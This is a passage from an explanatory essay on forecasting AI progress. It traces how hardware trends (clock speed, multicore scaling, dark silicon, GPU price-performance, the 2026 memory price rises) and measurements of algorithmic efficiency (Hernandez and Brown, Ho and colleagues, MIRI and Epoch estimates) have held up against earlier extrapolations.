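Kahng's 2013 account gives the most direct evidence, because he helped to set the numbers. When the contributors chose the 8 per cent figure in 2007, the clock speeds of products were already visibly flattening. They felt that forecasting zero growth would stall innovation in transistors and circuits that other kinds of chip needed. To fit 8 per cent growth within the power limit, they had to assume that switching activity would fall by 5 per cent a year, an assumption Kahng calls "magic".

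So the 2007 figure was at least partly a target, set above what recent products suggested. Kahng does not describe the 17 per cent rate as a target, and the contributors took it directly from expected transistor speeds. The distinction made little difference to an outsider such as Kurzweil, because both published numbers were too high and the table did not show by how much.

This failure is good evidence that forecasters can miss the end of a hardware trend, but weaker evidence that such an end is unpredictable. The contributors had access to the physics, the power formula and recent clock speeds, but they also had reasons to publish optimistic numbers. A forecaster without those reasons could have done better by checking the projections against products on sale.

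### More cores instead of faster ones

Chipmakers still got about twice as many transistors with each generation. They used many of the extra transistors to put several processor cores on one chip, an approach called multicore scaling. Each core could run its own program.

Slower clocks save power because they allow a lower voltage. The University of Cambridge's *Silicon Power and Technology* describes a small circuit that uses 576 milliwatts at 400 megahertz and 1.8 volts. At half that speed, it can run on 1.35 volts and uses 204 milliwatts. Two copies at the lower speed take as many steps per second as the fast circuit but use 408 milliwatts in total, 29 per cent less. They need twice as much silicon, and the program must be able to use both copies at once.

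Forecasts of core counts also needed revising. In 2001 the ITRS contributors expected the number of cores to double with every generation, starting at the 130 nm node. In 2007 they changed this to every other generation and assumed that each core would have more transistors instead. The change cut the forecast increase in cores over six generations from 64-fold to 8-fold. The later numbers held up better, at least for a while. Kahng judged in 2013 that his group's 2009 model was still accurate on core counts, although server chips had grown to about twice the area assumed in the model.

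More cores help only with work that can be divided. Gene Amdahl, a computer designer at IBM, made this point in 1967, and the formula that bears his name expresses it:

$$S = \frac{1}{(1-f) + f/n}$$

S is the speedup, f is the share of the original running time that the program can split perfectly among cores, and n is the number of cores. If a job needs 100 minutes on one core and 95 of those minutes can be split, 16 cores cut the 95 minutes to about 6 but leave the other 5 unchanged. The job then takes about 11 minutes, which is about 9 times faster. With unlimited cores it would still take 5 minutes, so the speedup can't exceed 20.

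Mark Hill and Michael Marty applied this to chip design in *Amdahl's Law in the Multicore Era* (2008). They treated a chip as a fixed budget of n units of area. A designer can make each unit into a small core, or merge r of them into a large core that runs √r times as fast as a small one. Four units therefore buy a core that is only twice as fast, which is a poor deal for work that can be split but worthwhile for work that can't. For a chip with one large core and the rest small, the speedup becomes

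$$S = \frac{1}{\dfrac{1-f}{\sqrt{r}} + \dfrac{f}{\sqrt{r} + n - r}}$$

The next table applies their model to a chip of 256 units running a program that is 95 per cent parallel.

| Design | Speedup over one small core |
|---|---|
| 256 small cores | 19× |
| 16 cores of 16 units each | 37× |
| One core of 64 units and 192 small cores | 91× |

The mixed chip beats Amdahl's ceiling of 20 because its large core runs the serial part eight times faster. Hill and Marty were therefore more hopeful than a simple reading of Amdahl's law suggests, but their model limits only chip area. It assumes that every core can run at once, which the end of Dennard scaling had put in doubt.

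### The dark silicon forecast

If voltage and clock speed stay fixed, each new generation uses about 1.4 times as much power per unit area. After five generations, a chip holds 32 times as many transistors, but running all of them would take over five times the original power. With no increase in power, the chip could run only about six times as many transistors as at the start, or less than a fifth of the total. Engineers use the term "dark silicon" for the part that has to stay off.

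In *Dark Silicon and the End of Multicore Scaling* (2011), Hadi Esmaeilzadeh and colleagues made a detailed forecast by combining projections for transistors with models of multicore chips and measurements of parallel programs. They estimated that somewhat more than half the chip would be dark at 8 nm. This was less than the simple calculation gives, because their projections still allowed voltage to fall a little further. They expected an average speedup of about 7.9 times over five generations, or roughly 1.5 times per generation.

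They described this as a nearly 24-fold gap from the goal of doubling performance every generation. That figure is the difference between the 32-fold gain that five doublings would give and the forecast gain of 7.9-fold. The goal is about four times the forecast.

The forecast implied that multicore chips would not replace the lost growth in clock speed. But it applied to the programs the researchers had measured, many of which could not keep a large number of cores busy, and it assumed general-purpose cores. Designers could also combine general-purpose cores with more efficient "helper engines" built for particular jobs, an option ITRS had described in 2001. A specialised circuit can stay off most of the time and still be worth the chip area it takes up if it uses far less energy when it is needed.

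### Why neural networks suit parallel chips

Graphics processors are designed for work that is almost entirely parallel. To draw an image, a computer has to calculate the colour of about two million pixels, and it can do most of them independently. A graphics processor therefore has thousands of simple arithmetic units instead of a few fast cores. It runs them at modest clock speeds and uses less of its area for the circuitry that helps an ordinary processor execute a single sequence of instructions quickly.

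Neural networks, the kind of program behind modern AI, happen to need the same type of hardware. Most of their computation is multiplying large grids of numbers, called matrices. Each number in the result is a sum of products, and none of these sums depends on another. Multiplying two 1,000-by-1,000 matrices produces a million sums, which a chip could in principle calculate at the same time.

In Amdahl's formula, the speedup from many cores depends heavily on how much of the program is parallel. With 1,000 cores, a program that is 95 per cent parallel runs about 20 times faster, and one that is 99.99 per cent parallel runs about 900 times faster. AI developers can also raise the parallel share by making the problem bigger. A wider network, for example, has larger matrices, which can use more arithmetic units at once. John Gustafson made the general argument in a 1988 reply to Amdahl, saying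 that people who get a larger computer tend to run larger problems on it, and that the serial part often grows little if at all.

High parallelism removes most of Amdahl's limit, but the power limit remains. Esmaeilzadeh and colleagues modelled ordinary chips and chips organised like graphics processors, and found that power constrained both. Other properties of neural networks make them easier to fit within a power budget. They can run at slow clock speeds, so designers can use lower voltages. They also need less numerical precision than most scientific software, and arithmetic on shorter numbers takes less energy.

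Specialised circuits also help, because so much of the work is the same operation repeated. *Defying Moore*, an article in *Communications of the ACM*, argues that specialised chips made at 12 nm can outperform leading 7 nm and 5 nm technology on such tasks. If so, forecasters cannot infer an AI chip's speed from its transistor density, just as they cannot infer it from its clock speed.

Developers can also get around the power limit of a single chip by spreading the work over many chips and paying for the extra electricity. This counts as growth in spending, not in hardware efficiency. It also has a limit, because training steps must run one after another, each starting from the settings that the last one produced. Extra chips let a developer process more examples per step, but beyond a certain number, additional examples improve each step very little.

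## Price-performance of AI chips after the slowdown

AI forecasters track price-performance, the computation obtained per dollar, because it determines how much computation a developer can buy with a fixed budget. It is one of the three factors in effective compute. Transistor counts are a poor guide to price-performance because denser chips cost more to make, and a chip with more transistors can still spend much of its time waiting for data.

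*Defying Moore* estimates what the industry gained by moving from the 12 nm node to the 3 nm node. Density rose sevenfold, but a wafer cost 2.6 times as much and the cost of a transistor only halved. A typical language-model job ran at most 2.9 times faster. In the article's model, such a job spends 64 per cent of its time on heavy arithmetic, 26 per cent moving data to and from memory, and 10 per cent on small operations limited by delays. The newer node makes the arithmetic 14.5 times faster and the small operations perhaps 2.6 times faster, but does nothing for memory:

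$$\frac{1}{\dfrac{0.64}{14.5} + \dfrac{0.26}{1} + \dfrac{0.10}{2.6}} \approx 2.9$$

This is Amdahl's formula again, with memory as the part that extra transistors can't speed up.

### Measuring computation per dollar

For a chip that its user buys outright, the calculation is

$$\text{FLOP per dollar} = \frac{\text{peak speed} \times \text{share of peak achieved} \times \text{working life}}{\text{price}}$$

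Nvidia's H100, the leading AI chip of 2023, sold for about $30,000 that year and can carry out about 990 trillion 16-bit operations a second. Epoch AI's *Trends in machine learning hardware* (2023) assumes a working life of two years, as Cotra's report did. Running at full speed for those two years, an H100 would deliver about 2.1 × 10¹⁸ FLOP per dollar.

Purchase prices leave out electricity and cooling, as Our World in Data's *GPU computational performance per dollar* (2025) points out, and often the server around the chip too. Rental prices cover all of these plus the owner's profit, so they are closer to what a developer without its own data centre pays, but they also change with demand. At 2 dollars an hour, an H100 delivers at most 1.8 × 10¹⁸ FLOP per dollar.

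Chips rarely run at their peak speed. Epoch estimates that they reach between 20 and 70 per cent of it in AI training. Better software can raise that share, but a forecaster who counts the gain as both cheaper hardware and algorithmic efficiency counts it twice. Double counting is a risk with claims like one from SemiAnalysis, a chip-industry research firm, that Nvidia's Blackwell chips generate 30 times as much text per second as its older Hopper chips did a year before.

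Measured price-performance also depends on the number format. Computers can calculate faster when numbers are stored in fewer binary digits, or bits. The H100 carries out 990 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers and 1,980 trillion on 8-bit numbers, so its price-performance is twice as high with 8-bit numbers if both kinds of operation count equally. Epoch AI's newest series multiplies the number of operations by their length in bits, which gives the H100 the same score in both formats. Adjusting for inflation makes less difference over a few years. Price-performance in that series grows by 49 per cent a year in constant dollars and 45 per cent without the adjustment.

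### Trends since the slowdown

Grace (2017), of the forecasting project AI Impacts, checked whether the price of computing was still falling at its usual rate. For a couple of decades, it had fallen tenfold about every four years. According to her two best sources, a tenfold drop was now taking about twelve years. She called the result tentative because price records conflicted and fixing one error tended to expose several more.

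Later estimates show faster growth than she found, though not a return to the old rate.

| Estimate | Period | Growth per year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grace, older rate | a couple of decades before the slowdown | 78% | 1.2 years |
| Grace, recent rate | the last few years before 2017 | 21% | 3.6 years |
| Epoch AI, general graphics processors | 2006–2021 | 32% | 2.5 years |
| Epoch AI, machine-learning chips | 2010–2023 | 39% | 2.1 years |
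| Epoch AI, newest series | 2023–2025 | 49% | 1.7 years |

Between the last two estimates, Epoch AI's *Performance per Dollar Improves Around 30% Each Year* (Rahman, 2024) gave a lower figure. An earlier Epoch AI study lists an outside estimate of a 4.4-year doubling time.

The rows do not all measure the same thing. Epoch's 2023 estimates use the speed of individual chips on 32-bit numbers, which leaves out most of what AI chips are built for. The newest series divides the total computing power of all the AI chips sold in a quarter, across 24 models, by what buyers spent on them, so it depends on which chips people buy as well as which ones exist. In this series, price-performance grew only 6 per cent a year until mid-2024, then roughly doubled in a year as buyers moved to Blackwell. Someone who measured the trend in mid-2024 could easily have concluded that a second slowdown was under way.

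It is also unclear whether growth has accelerated since 2023. The newest doubling time has a 90 per cent interval of 1.4 to 2.3 years, which overlaps the range of 1.6 to 2.9 years for machine-learning chips in the 2023 study. Growth calculated from only the first and last quarters of the new series is about 40 per cent a year, rather than 49 per cent.

### Gains that engineers can repeat

Total growth can stay steady even as some of its sources run out, as Moore noticed in 1975. Nvidia's chief scientist, Bill Dally, broke down by source a thousandfold rise over ten years in how fast a single Nvidia chip runs AI models. The table follows the slides in Hot Chips' *Keynote NVIDIA Hardware for Deep Learning* (2023), except for the sparsity figure, which comes from Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia Outlines Jensen 'Huang's Law' of Computing* (2023).

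| Source of gain | Factor | Share of the total logarithm |
|---|---|---|
| Simpler number formats | 16× | 40% |
| Instructions that do more work at once | 12.5× | 37% |
| Smaller transistors | 2.5× | 13% |
| Sparsity (skipping multiplications by zero) | 2× | 10% |

These are Nvidia's own figures for peak speed, and they don't account for price. The total also depends on sparsity, which helps only if developers set many of a network's values to zero. Epoch lists the H100 at half the speed on Nvidia's chart because Epoch excludes sparsity. Still, by Nvidia's figures, smaller transistors supplied only about an eighth of the growth, so a forecast based on transistor density alone would have missed most of it.

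Engineers can use each cut in number length only once. The chips on Dally's chart went from 32-bit to 8-bit numbers, and Blackwell chips can calculate with 4-bit ones, so two halvings remain before numbers reach a single bit. The returns also seem to be shrinking. Epoch found that chips with matrix units ran on average 8 times as fast with 16-bit numbers as with ordinary 32-bit arithmetic, 13 times with 8-bit numbers and 18 times with 4-bit ones. The eightfold gain from 16-bit numbers alone equals about seven years of progress at the rate for 32-bit arithmetic.

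The gain from matrix units is also largely one-time. A chip must fetch and decode every instruction, and a matrix instruction spreads that overhead over many more operations than an ordinary one. On Nvidia's chart, peak speed rose almost sixfold between the P100 of 2016 and the V100 of 2017, the first Nvidia chip with matrix units. Later chips can have larger units, but these save little once the overhead is already small.

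Shrinking transistors can improve chips repeatedly, though each new node now adds less. Epoch AI, introducing its hardware database, estimates that chip speed grows by about 20 per cent a year without the gains from matrix units and shorter number formats, while Rahman, in *The computational performance of machine learning hardware has doubled every 2.3 years*, gives 36 per cent for 16-bit arithmetic. If growth in price-performance slowed to that range, price-performance would rise between 2.1-fold and 3.4-fold in four years, compared with 4.9-fold at 49 per cent a year.

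Memory also keeps improving, but more slowly. In Epoch's 2023 data, the memory capacity and speed of AI chips doubled about every four years, while arithmetic speed doubled every 2.3 years. As the gap widens, chips spend more of their time waiting for data.

Manufacturing equipment cannot print a single piece of silicon larger than about 858 square millimetres, so companies join several pieces in one package and place memory beside them. They can keep adding pieces, but two pieces of silicon cost about twice as much as one, so packaging improves speed per chip more than speed per dollar. Packaging can also hold up production. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* identifies packaging and high-bandwidth memory, not processor silicon, as the bottlenecks on AI chip output in 2025.

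Part of an AI chip's price is the seller's margin, which can fall without any engineering progress. Nvidia's gross margin is about 75 per cent, so it charges four dollars for every dollar of production cost. If competition cut the margin to 50 per cent, the price would halve and price-performance would double, but lower margins could not produce many such doublings. Google's TPU v6e has about 2.5 times the price-performance of Nvidia's GB300 in Epoch's series, partly because Epoch prices it at what Google pays its manufacturing partners.

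### Forecasts that missed in both directions

In a 1995 talk, the trade journalist Peter Coffee extrapolated ten years of growth from the speed and price of a 1988 and a 1993 Intel processor. He predicted a chip 42 times as fast as the newer one for 790 dollars. He thought this was daring, because many people doubted that Intel's basic design could keep getting faster. In *Dont Sell Tech Growth Short*, Coffee (2006) compared the forecast with a 320-dollar chip then on sale and concluded that price-performance was almost 12 times better than he had predicted.

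His own figures imply an error of about 6 times, not 12. The clock ran 2.3 times as fast as he had forecast, and the price was about 2.5 times lower than forecast. Multiplying these gives most of the error, because he had already predicted a threefold gain in work per clock cycle, and the new chip's two cores together did 3.2 times as much as the old chip. He also allowed the industry an extra year, since the chip was on sale 11 years after the talk. Even so, the forecast was much too low.

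Anyone who extended the old rate after the slowdown overestimated the gains in price-performance. Over ten years, the old rate that Grace reports gives a 316-fold gain, and the slower rate gives about a 7-fold gain.

### Shortages and rising prices in 2026

In 2026 the price of existing hardware rose, in large part because memory became more expensive. Contract prices for DRAM rose by 90 to 95 per cent in the first quarter, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia reportedly warns biggest customers of 15% price hikes on AI servers* (2026), and analysts projected a further rise of 58 to 63 per cent in the second. AI chips use high-bandwidth memory, which is made of stacked DRAM and takes about four times as much wafer area as ordinary DRAM. When manufacturers switched production to it, they had less capacity for other kinds of memory.

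In August, Nvidia's large customers learned that servers shipped from early 2027 would in many cases cost over 15 per cent more, according to a Bloomberg report in The Straits Times, *Nvidia customers notified about AI-related price hikes above 15%*. At Epoch's 49 per cent growth rate, a 15 per cent increase would cancel only about four months of progress.

Rental prices rose by much more. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* (2026) puts the hourly price of an H100 on a one-year contract at 1.70 dollars in October 2025 and 2.35 dollars in March 2026. A new customer in March therefore got 28 per cent less computation per dollar from the same chip, although most people in the market had expected older chips to get cheaper as Blackwell arrived.

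Rents kept rising, but reports differ on how much. In October the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz published figures from the data company Ornn. Asianet Newsable's *NVDA Stock Ticks Higher Overnight* reports that rents had risen since January by 35 per cent for the H100 and 160 per cent for the newer H200. The Russian article *ИИ возвращает в строй старые видеокарты Nvidia* (2026) gives 54 and 143 per cent. One of these pairs of figures may instead measure the gap between actual rents and an accounting schedule for ageing chips.

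Earlier, H100 rental prices fell from $8 an hour to $2 as a shortage turned into a glut, according to an analysis linked by Willison (2024). Computation per dollar quadrupled with no change in the chip, a gain that would take about three and a half years at Epoch's rate.

Unlike the end of Dennard scaling, these swings did not come from a physical limit. In 2026 engineers could still build better chips, but buyers wanted more of them than factories could supply. A forecaster who correctly predicts how chips will improve can therefore still be wrong about their prices for several years.

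Hard drives are an earlier example, although the cause was a loss of supply. Their cost per gigabyte had fallen exponentially for about 30 years when floods in Thailand destroyed some of the factories in October 2011. Prices rose, and online storage companies that had planned on ever-cheaper drives struggled to keep their own prices down. Muehlhauser and Rieber found that hard-drive prices then stayed fairly flat instead of falling back to the old trend. A temporary shock can therefore keep prices above the old trend for a long time.

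Memory prices are forecast to ease, but not soon. The market research firm TrendForce expects ordinary DRAM prices to level off in the second half of 2027 and fall in 2028 (UDN, *需求能見度低、供應鏈轉趨保守 集邦估DRAM合約價明年Q4反轉向下*, 2026). But industry sources cited in Han's *DRAM price gains fall short as supply shrinks up to 50%* (2026) expect supply from the leading manufacturers to shrink by 30 to 50 per cent for two or three quarters.

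Demand pushes up prices, but it also raises spending, which is the other side of the effective-compute formula. TrendForce's *Memory Prices Soar; DRAM and NAND Flash to Account for 68%* (2026) projects that large cloud companies will almost double their capital spending in 2026, with memory taking 47 per cent of the total. If spending on chips doubles, a year's purchases contain about three times as much computing power as the previous year's when price-performance grows by 49 per cent, and twice as much when it doesn't grow. A forecaster who underestimates demand will underestimate both spending and prices, and the two errors will partly cancel.

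It is too early to say whether price-performance is still growing at the earlier rate. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026), updated in November, repeats the 49 per cent figure, but its underlying data stop in December 2025, before most of these price rises. Computation per dollar clearly fell for people renting existing chips, but it may still be rising for buyers of new ones, though measuring by peak speed could overstate the growth. ITHome's *AI 需求旺盛致内存供应紧张，集邦咨询预估 2026Q4 DRAM 合约价环比涨 20%* (2026) reports that Nvidia is considering a third less memory for each of its coming Rubin Ultra chips, a reduction that would not show up in a measure of peak speed.

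### How the extrapolation would have done

Epoch estimates that Nvidia's 2025 GB300 is about 37 times as cost-effective as the P100 was at its launch in 2016, adjusted for inflation. That is a doubling every 1.7 years, the same rate as in the newest series. The table compares this gain with the gains several simple rules would have predicted over those nine years.

| Rule applied from 2016 | Predicted gain | Error |
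|---|---|---|
| Older price-performance rate (tenfold every 4 years) | 178× | 4.8 times too high |
| Price-performance doubles every 2 years | 23× | 1.6 times too low |
| Price-performance tracks density, doubling every 2.5 years | 12× | 3 times too low |
| Slower price-performance rate (tenfold every 12 years) | 5.6× | 6.6 times too low |
| Price-performance tracks clock speed, which is flat | 1× | 37 times too low |

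The comparison uses only two chips and their peak speeds, and it ends before the price rises of 2026. Still, a forecaster who assumed that price-performance would double every two years would have done well, and better than one who relied on density or clock speed. Choosing a rate was difficult because the two in Grace's 2017 post give predictions that differ by a factor of 32, and the more recent rate was slightly less accurate than the older one.

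## How algorithmic efficiency is measured, and how steady it has been

Unlike computing power, algorithmic efficiency has no market price, so researchers have to infer it by holding performance fixed and comparing two dates:

$$\text{gain} = \frac{\text{computation needed at the earlier date}}{\text{computation needed at the later date}}$$

If efficiency improves G-fold over t months, the computation needed halves every t × ln 2 / ln G months. Published estimates of the yearly gain range from under 2-fold to about 60-fold, partly because researchers use the same name for different measures.

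### Retraining old and new models

The most direct method is to train an old model and a newer one to the same standard and compare how many operations each took. Hernandez and Brown (2020), in *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, did this for AlexNet, the 2012 image-recognition network that started the current wave of interest in neural networks. Their copy of AlexNet named the object in a photograph within five guesses 79.1 per cent of the time. They calculated the training computation later designs needed to match that accuracy, multiplying the operations per image by the number of images in the training set and the number of passes through it.

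By 2019 the computation needed had fallen 44-fold, halving about every 16 months. The table lists the designs that set a new record and compares them with a constant halving time of 16 months, counting in whole years.

| Year | Design | Measured gain | Gain at a constant rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2012 | AlexNet | 1× | 1× |
| 2014 | GoogLeNet | 4.3× | 2.8× |
| 2017 | MobileNet | 11× | 13× |
| 2017 | ShuffleNet | 21× | 13× |
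| 2018 | ShuffleNet v2 | 25× | 23× |
| 2019 | EfficientNet | 44× | 38× |

The trend fits the data well over seven years, although no design set a record between 2014 and 2017. The inventions behind the gains had little in common. GoogLeNet needed one-eleventh as many passes through the training data as AlexNet, but each pass took 2.6 times as much computation. EfficientNet needed one twenty-second as many passes as AlexNet, and each took half as much computation as AlexNet's.

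Small choices changed the measured gain. AlexNet reached almost all of its accuracy in the first 62 of its 90 training passes, and if its designers had stopped there, the gain would have been 30-fold. Over seven years, that lowers the yearly gain only from about 1.7-fold to 1.6-fold.

Efficiency improved faster on other tasks. In machine translation, the computation needed to match a 2014 system fell 61-fold in three years. Hernandez and Brown also found an eightfold gain in the board game Go within a year and a fivefold gain in the video game Dota within two months, but each was largely the work of one research group.

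They believe their method underestimates progress because it counts gains only after someone first reaches the target performance. A 2013 game-playing program might have needed a thousand times more computation than AlphaGo to play Go as well, but nobody ran that experiment, so the method doesn't count that saving. The method counts operations, so it leaves out gains from shorter number formats and fuller use of chips, and a forecaster won't count those gains twice.

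### Fitting a scaling law with a time term

Retraining covers only a few models because somebody has to train each one again. In 2022, Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu introduced a statistical method for image recognition that can use published results instead. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) applied it to text.

They start from a scaling law, a formula that predicts a model's error from its size and its training data:

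$$L = E + \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}}$$

L is the loss, a measure of how badly the model predicts the next piece of text. N is the number of adjustable settings in the model, D is the amount of training text, and E is the loss that would remain if N and D were unlimited. The other letters are constants that researchers estimate from data.

Under this formula, a model from 2013 and one from 2023 with the same N and D should perform equally well. To allow for progress, Ho and colleagues assume that each setting and each piece of text counts for more as time passes:

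$$N_{\text{eff}} = N e^{g_N t} \qquad D_{\text{eff}} = D e^{g_D t}$$

Researchers then find the growth rates, g_N and g_D, that best fit the record. Training a model with N parameters on D tokens takes about 6ND operations, so efficiency grows at the rate g_N + g_D, and the computation needed to reach a given level of performance halves every ln 2 / (g_N + g_D) years.

Across 231 language models published between 2012 and 2023, the compute needed to reach a given level of performance halved every 8.4 months, with a 95 per cent interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months. That is a 2.7-fold gain in efficiency per year (interval 1.8 to 6.3), close to the estimate of about 3-fold in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*.

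According to *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), Erdil and Besiroglu found that the compute needed to reach a given performance on ImageNet halved every 9 months, with a 95 per cent interval of 4 to 25 months. This is equivalent to efficiency growing 2.5-fold a year, with an interval of 1.4-fold to 8-fold. Hernandez and Brown's estimate for ImageNet was much slower, at 16 months, but it falls within the 4-to-25-month interval.

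The language result depends on the chosen formula. Ho and colleagues tested about 90 variants by leaving out one model at a time and checking how well a formula fitted to the rest predicted it. The ten best variants give a similar central estimate, a doubling time of 7.8 months, but the interval widens to between 1.5 and 17.6 months. If efficiency doubled every 1.5 months, it would grow 256-fold a year.

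One of the study's co-authors has since become more doubtful. In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, he gives a wider interval for the study's estimate, 1.5-fold to 64-fold a year, calculated from updated data. He also accepts the researcher Parker Whitfill's objection that the formula wrongly treats all laboratories as equally skilled at any given date, which could bias the estimate in either direction. Progress might be as much as nine times slower than the study found.

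Later evidence supports the objection. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026) finds that developers differ by up to 61-fold in the computation they need to reach a given capability, while the gains shared by all developers were only 7.5-fold over the period studied. If the mix of developers in a dataset changes from year to year, ignoring these differences can make the change look like progress.

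### Working back from a combined score

Ho and colleagues measured how well models predict text, which is only loosely related to what people use them for. Tests of practical skills are closer to real use, but models soon get nearly everything right, and their scores then become too similar to compare. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* addresses this by combining 38 tests into one scale. It assigns each model a capability and each test a difficulty, and a model should score 50 per cent on a test whose difficulty equals its capability. Two models that never took the same test can then be compared using the results of other models that took both tests.

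The researchers relate capability C to training compute F through a simple equation:

$$C = k \ln F + b$$

Here k is the amount of capability that extra compute buys, and b is the quality of the algorithms. They estimated the yearly gain in three steps:

1. They took three generations of LLaMA models. Within each generation the developer had trained models of several sizes by the same recipe, so differences in capability reflected compute alone. The average k was 0.168.
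2. They subtracted k ln F from the capability of every model to get b. Among models at the frontier, b rose by 0.297 a year.
3. They asked how much extra compute would have produced the same rise. The answer is e^(0.297/0.168), or about 6-fold a year.

The estimate is 5-fold for the first LLaMA generation (with a 95 per cent interval of 2 to 10), 4-fold for the second (1 to 10) and 20-fold for LLaMA 3.1 (7 to 50). A low k raises the estimate in two ways, because it attributes more of the improvement to algorithms and increases the compute needed to match that improvement. The researchers distrust the LLaMA 3.1 figure but found no good reason to drop it.

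They also estimated k from all the models at once, which lowers the yearly gain to 2.7-fold, with an interval of 1.1 to 6.5. This estimate probably overstates the effect of compute, because newer models tend to have both more compute and better algorithms.

### Timing how fast later models catch up

A simpler approach doesn't require a scaling law. The researcher picks a score, finds the first model to reach it, and looks for later models that reach it with less training compute than any before them. The slope of a line through these record-setting models is the rate of progress.

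MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) applies this to models released between 2023 and 2025, using an index that averages ten tests. The median across score levels is 16-fold a year. A weighted average, with weights chosen by judgement, is 57-fold, rounded to 60 in the title. For example, a Qwen model released seven and a half months after another performed better with about a tenth of the training compute, which works out at about 40-fold a year.

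Estimates of the yearly efficiency gain at individual capability levels range from 2-fold to almost 30,000-fold. The highest is for a level that Grok 3 reached with a very large amount of compute, about a week before Claude 3.7 Sonnet reached it with far less. That difference in compute did not come from a week of algorithmic progress. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* uses the same method and finds gains from 2-fold to 400-fold, with a median of about 10-fold. GPT-5 matched Grok 4 a month later with a fifth of the compute, and extending that rate for a year would imply a gain of 5¹², or about 244 million-fold.

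Rohin Shah of Google DeepMind, who also worked on *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, objected in a comment on the full post that the result depended heavily on Grok 3 and Llama 3.1-405B, whose developers had made up for inefficient methods with huge amounts of compute. A rerun without those two models gave a weighted average of 44-fold and the same median of 16-fold, and Shah withdrew that part of his criticism. He still considered the method unreliable because its results varied so much, but agreed that 3-fold is too low for this kind of progress.

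The two sides then made forecasts for the same target, and disagreed far less about the outcome than about the method. A model released in September 2025 had scored about 65 on the index after training with 3.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP. MIRI forecast that within a year somebody would match it with a twentieth of that compute, and Shah forecast a thirteenth.

### Why the estimates disagree

The table gives all rates as yearly gains. Where a study reported a halving time, the figures are converted.

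| Estimate | Years covered | Central estimate | Interval or range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hernandez and Brown, images | 2012–2019 | 1.7× | none given |
| Erdil and Besiroglu, images | to 2022 | 2.5× | 1.4–8× (95%) |
| Ho and colleagues, text | 2012–2023 | 2.7× | 1.8–6.3× (95%) |
| *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, main method | 2023–2025 | 6× | 1–50× across model families |
| MIRI, median of score levels | 2023–2025 | 16× | 2–30,000× across levels |
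| MIRI, weighted average | 2023–2025 | 57× | same levels |
| MIRI, overall judgement | recent and next year | 20× | 2–200× (80%) |
| Epoch AI, essay author's judgement | recent | 10× | 2–50× (80%) |

The range has not narrowed since. *The Closing Window*, an August 2026 paper on governing AI, cites estimates from 3-fold to 60-fold.

The highest figures describe catching up, which is easier than reaching a result first. Followers know that the result is possible, may learn how the leader did it, and can train on the leader's output. Forecasters can use the rate of catching up to predict how soon a capability will spread to developers with small budgets. To predict when a capability will first appear, they need the rate at the frontier, and most central estimates meant to measure it are between 3-fold and 10-fold.

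The measured rate of progress also depends on the target. Astral Codex Ten argues that progress looks slower on easy tasks such as matching AlexNet, where researchers have already found the simple improvements, than on hard ones. This would explain why translation improved faster than image recognition. Within image recognition, though, Hernandez and Brown found a halving time of 17 months for a harder target, close to the 16 months for matching AlexNet.

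Most of these studies also count better training data as an algorithmic gain, and Ho and colleagues say they cannot separate the effects of data and algorithms. The Epoch essay attributes most of the improvement to data, partly because algorithms have changed too little to explain the total gain. A 10-fold yearly gain would make DeepSeek-V3 about a million times more efficient than GPT-2, which came out almost six years earlier, yet the two models have much the same basic design.

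One way to get better data is distillation, in which a small model learns from the output of a large one. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97 per cent of the original model's capabilities with 3 per cent of its training compute. Researchers usually count only the small model's compute, so the saving looks like algorithmic progress even though somebody had to train the large model first. Distillation doesn't explain all of the measured progress, however. Adding distilled models back into the data lowered the estimate in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* slightly, from 6-fold to 5-fold.

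The estimates also differ because of how they treat post-training, the further training that turns a text predictor into a useful assistant. Ho and colleagues leave it out, while the later studies include part of it. According to the Epoch essay, early reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, achieved a roughly 10-fold gain on some tests. But these models also use more compute for each answer. A study that counts only training compute misses this increase, so it treats the shift of compute from training to use as a pure saving.

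Developers may also tune their models to well-known tests, which would inflate every estimate that relies on scores. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* compares tests that leading laboratories report with tests they do not. Models did better on the reported tests by about a fifth of a year's progress, but the difference could be due to chance.

### The falling price of a fixed capability

Falling prices for AI services, which some people cite as evidence of algorithmic progress, can also reflect cheaper hardware and lower profit margins. Suppose the price of a given capability falls 6-fold in a year. If hardware becomes 1.5 times cheaper and sellers competing for customers lower their margins enough to cut prices by a further quarter, the remaining 3-fold fall comes from algorithms that need less computation.

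The cost of training a model can fall much further than the computation it requires. In a contest called DAWNBench, entrants cut the cost of training an image classifier to a set accuracy from $2,323 to $12.60, a 184-fold fall. Hernandez and Brown measured only a 10-fold fall in operations for the same accuracy, though over a different period. Cheaper cloud services, better chips and fuller use of those chips also helped to lower the cost.

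For language models, the choice of unit makes a large difference. Companies charge by the token, a short piece of text. MIRI's post finds that the price per token at a given score fell 37-fold a year at the median level. But newer models often write many more tokens per answer. The second Qwen model in the earlier example cost more to run than the first, although its price per token was similar.

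Gundlach and colleagues allowed for this in a November 2025 study, which the post quotes. They found that the price of reaching a given test score fell 5-fold to 10-fold a year. When they looked only at open models, to limit the effect of competition on profit margins, and divided out the fall in hardware prices, about 3-fold a year remained. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* points out that this is close to the rate Ho and colleagues found for training. The agreement is encouraging because the two studies use different data, but both have wide margins of error.

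Newer price data are too limited to show whether the price of a task is still falling. *The Price of Intelligence* (2026) multiplies each model's posted price by the tokens it uses on a fixed set of tasks. Its central estimate is that the price per task rose from April 2025 onward, but the interval runs from a substantial fall to a large rise. Two-thirds of the observations rely on token counts measured later, in the summer of 2026, and the data cover only 14 of the 87 models that offered the lowest cost for their quality.

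### Evidence from outside machine learning

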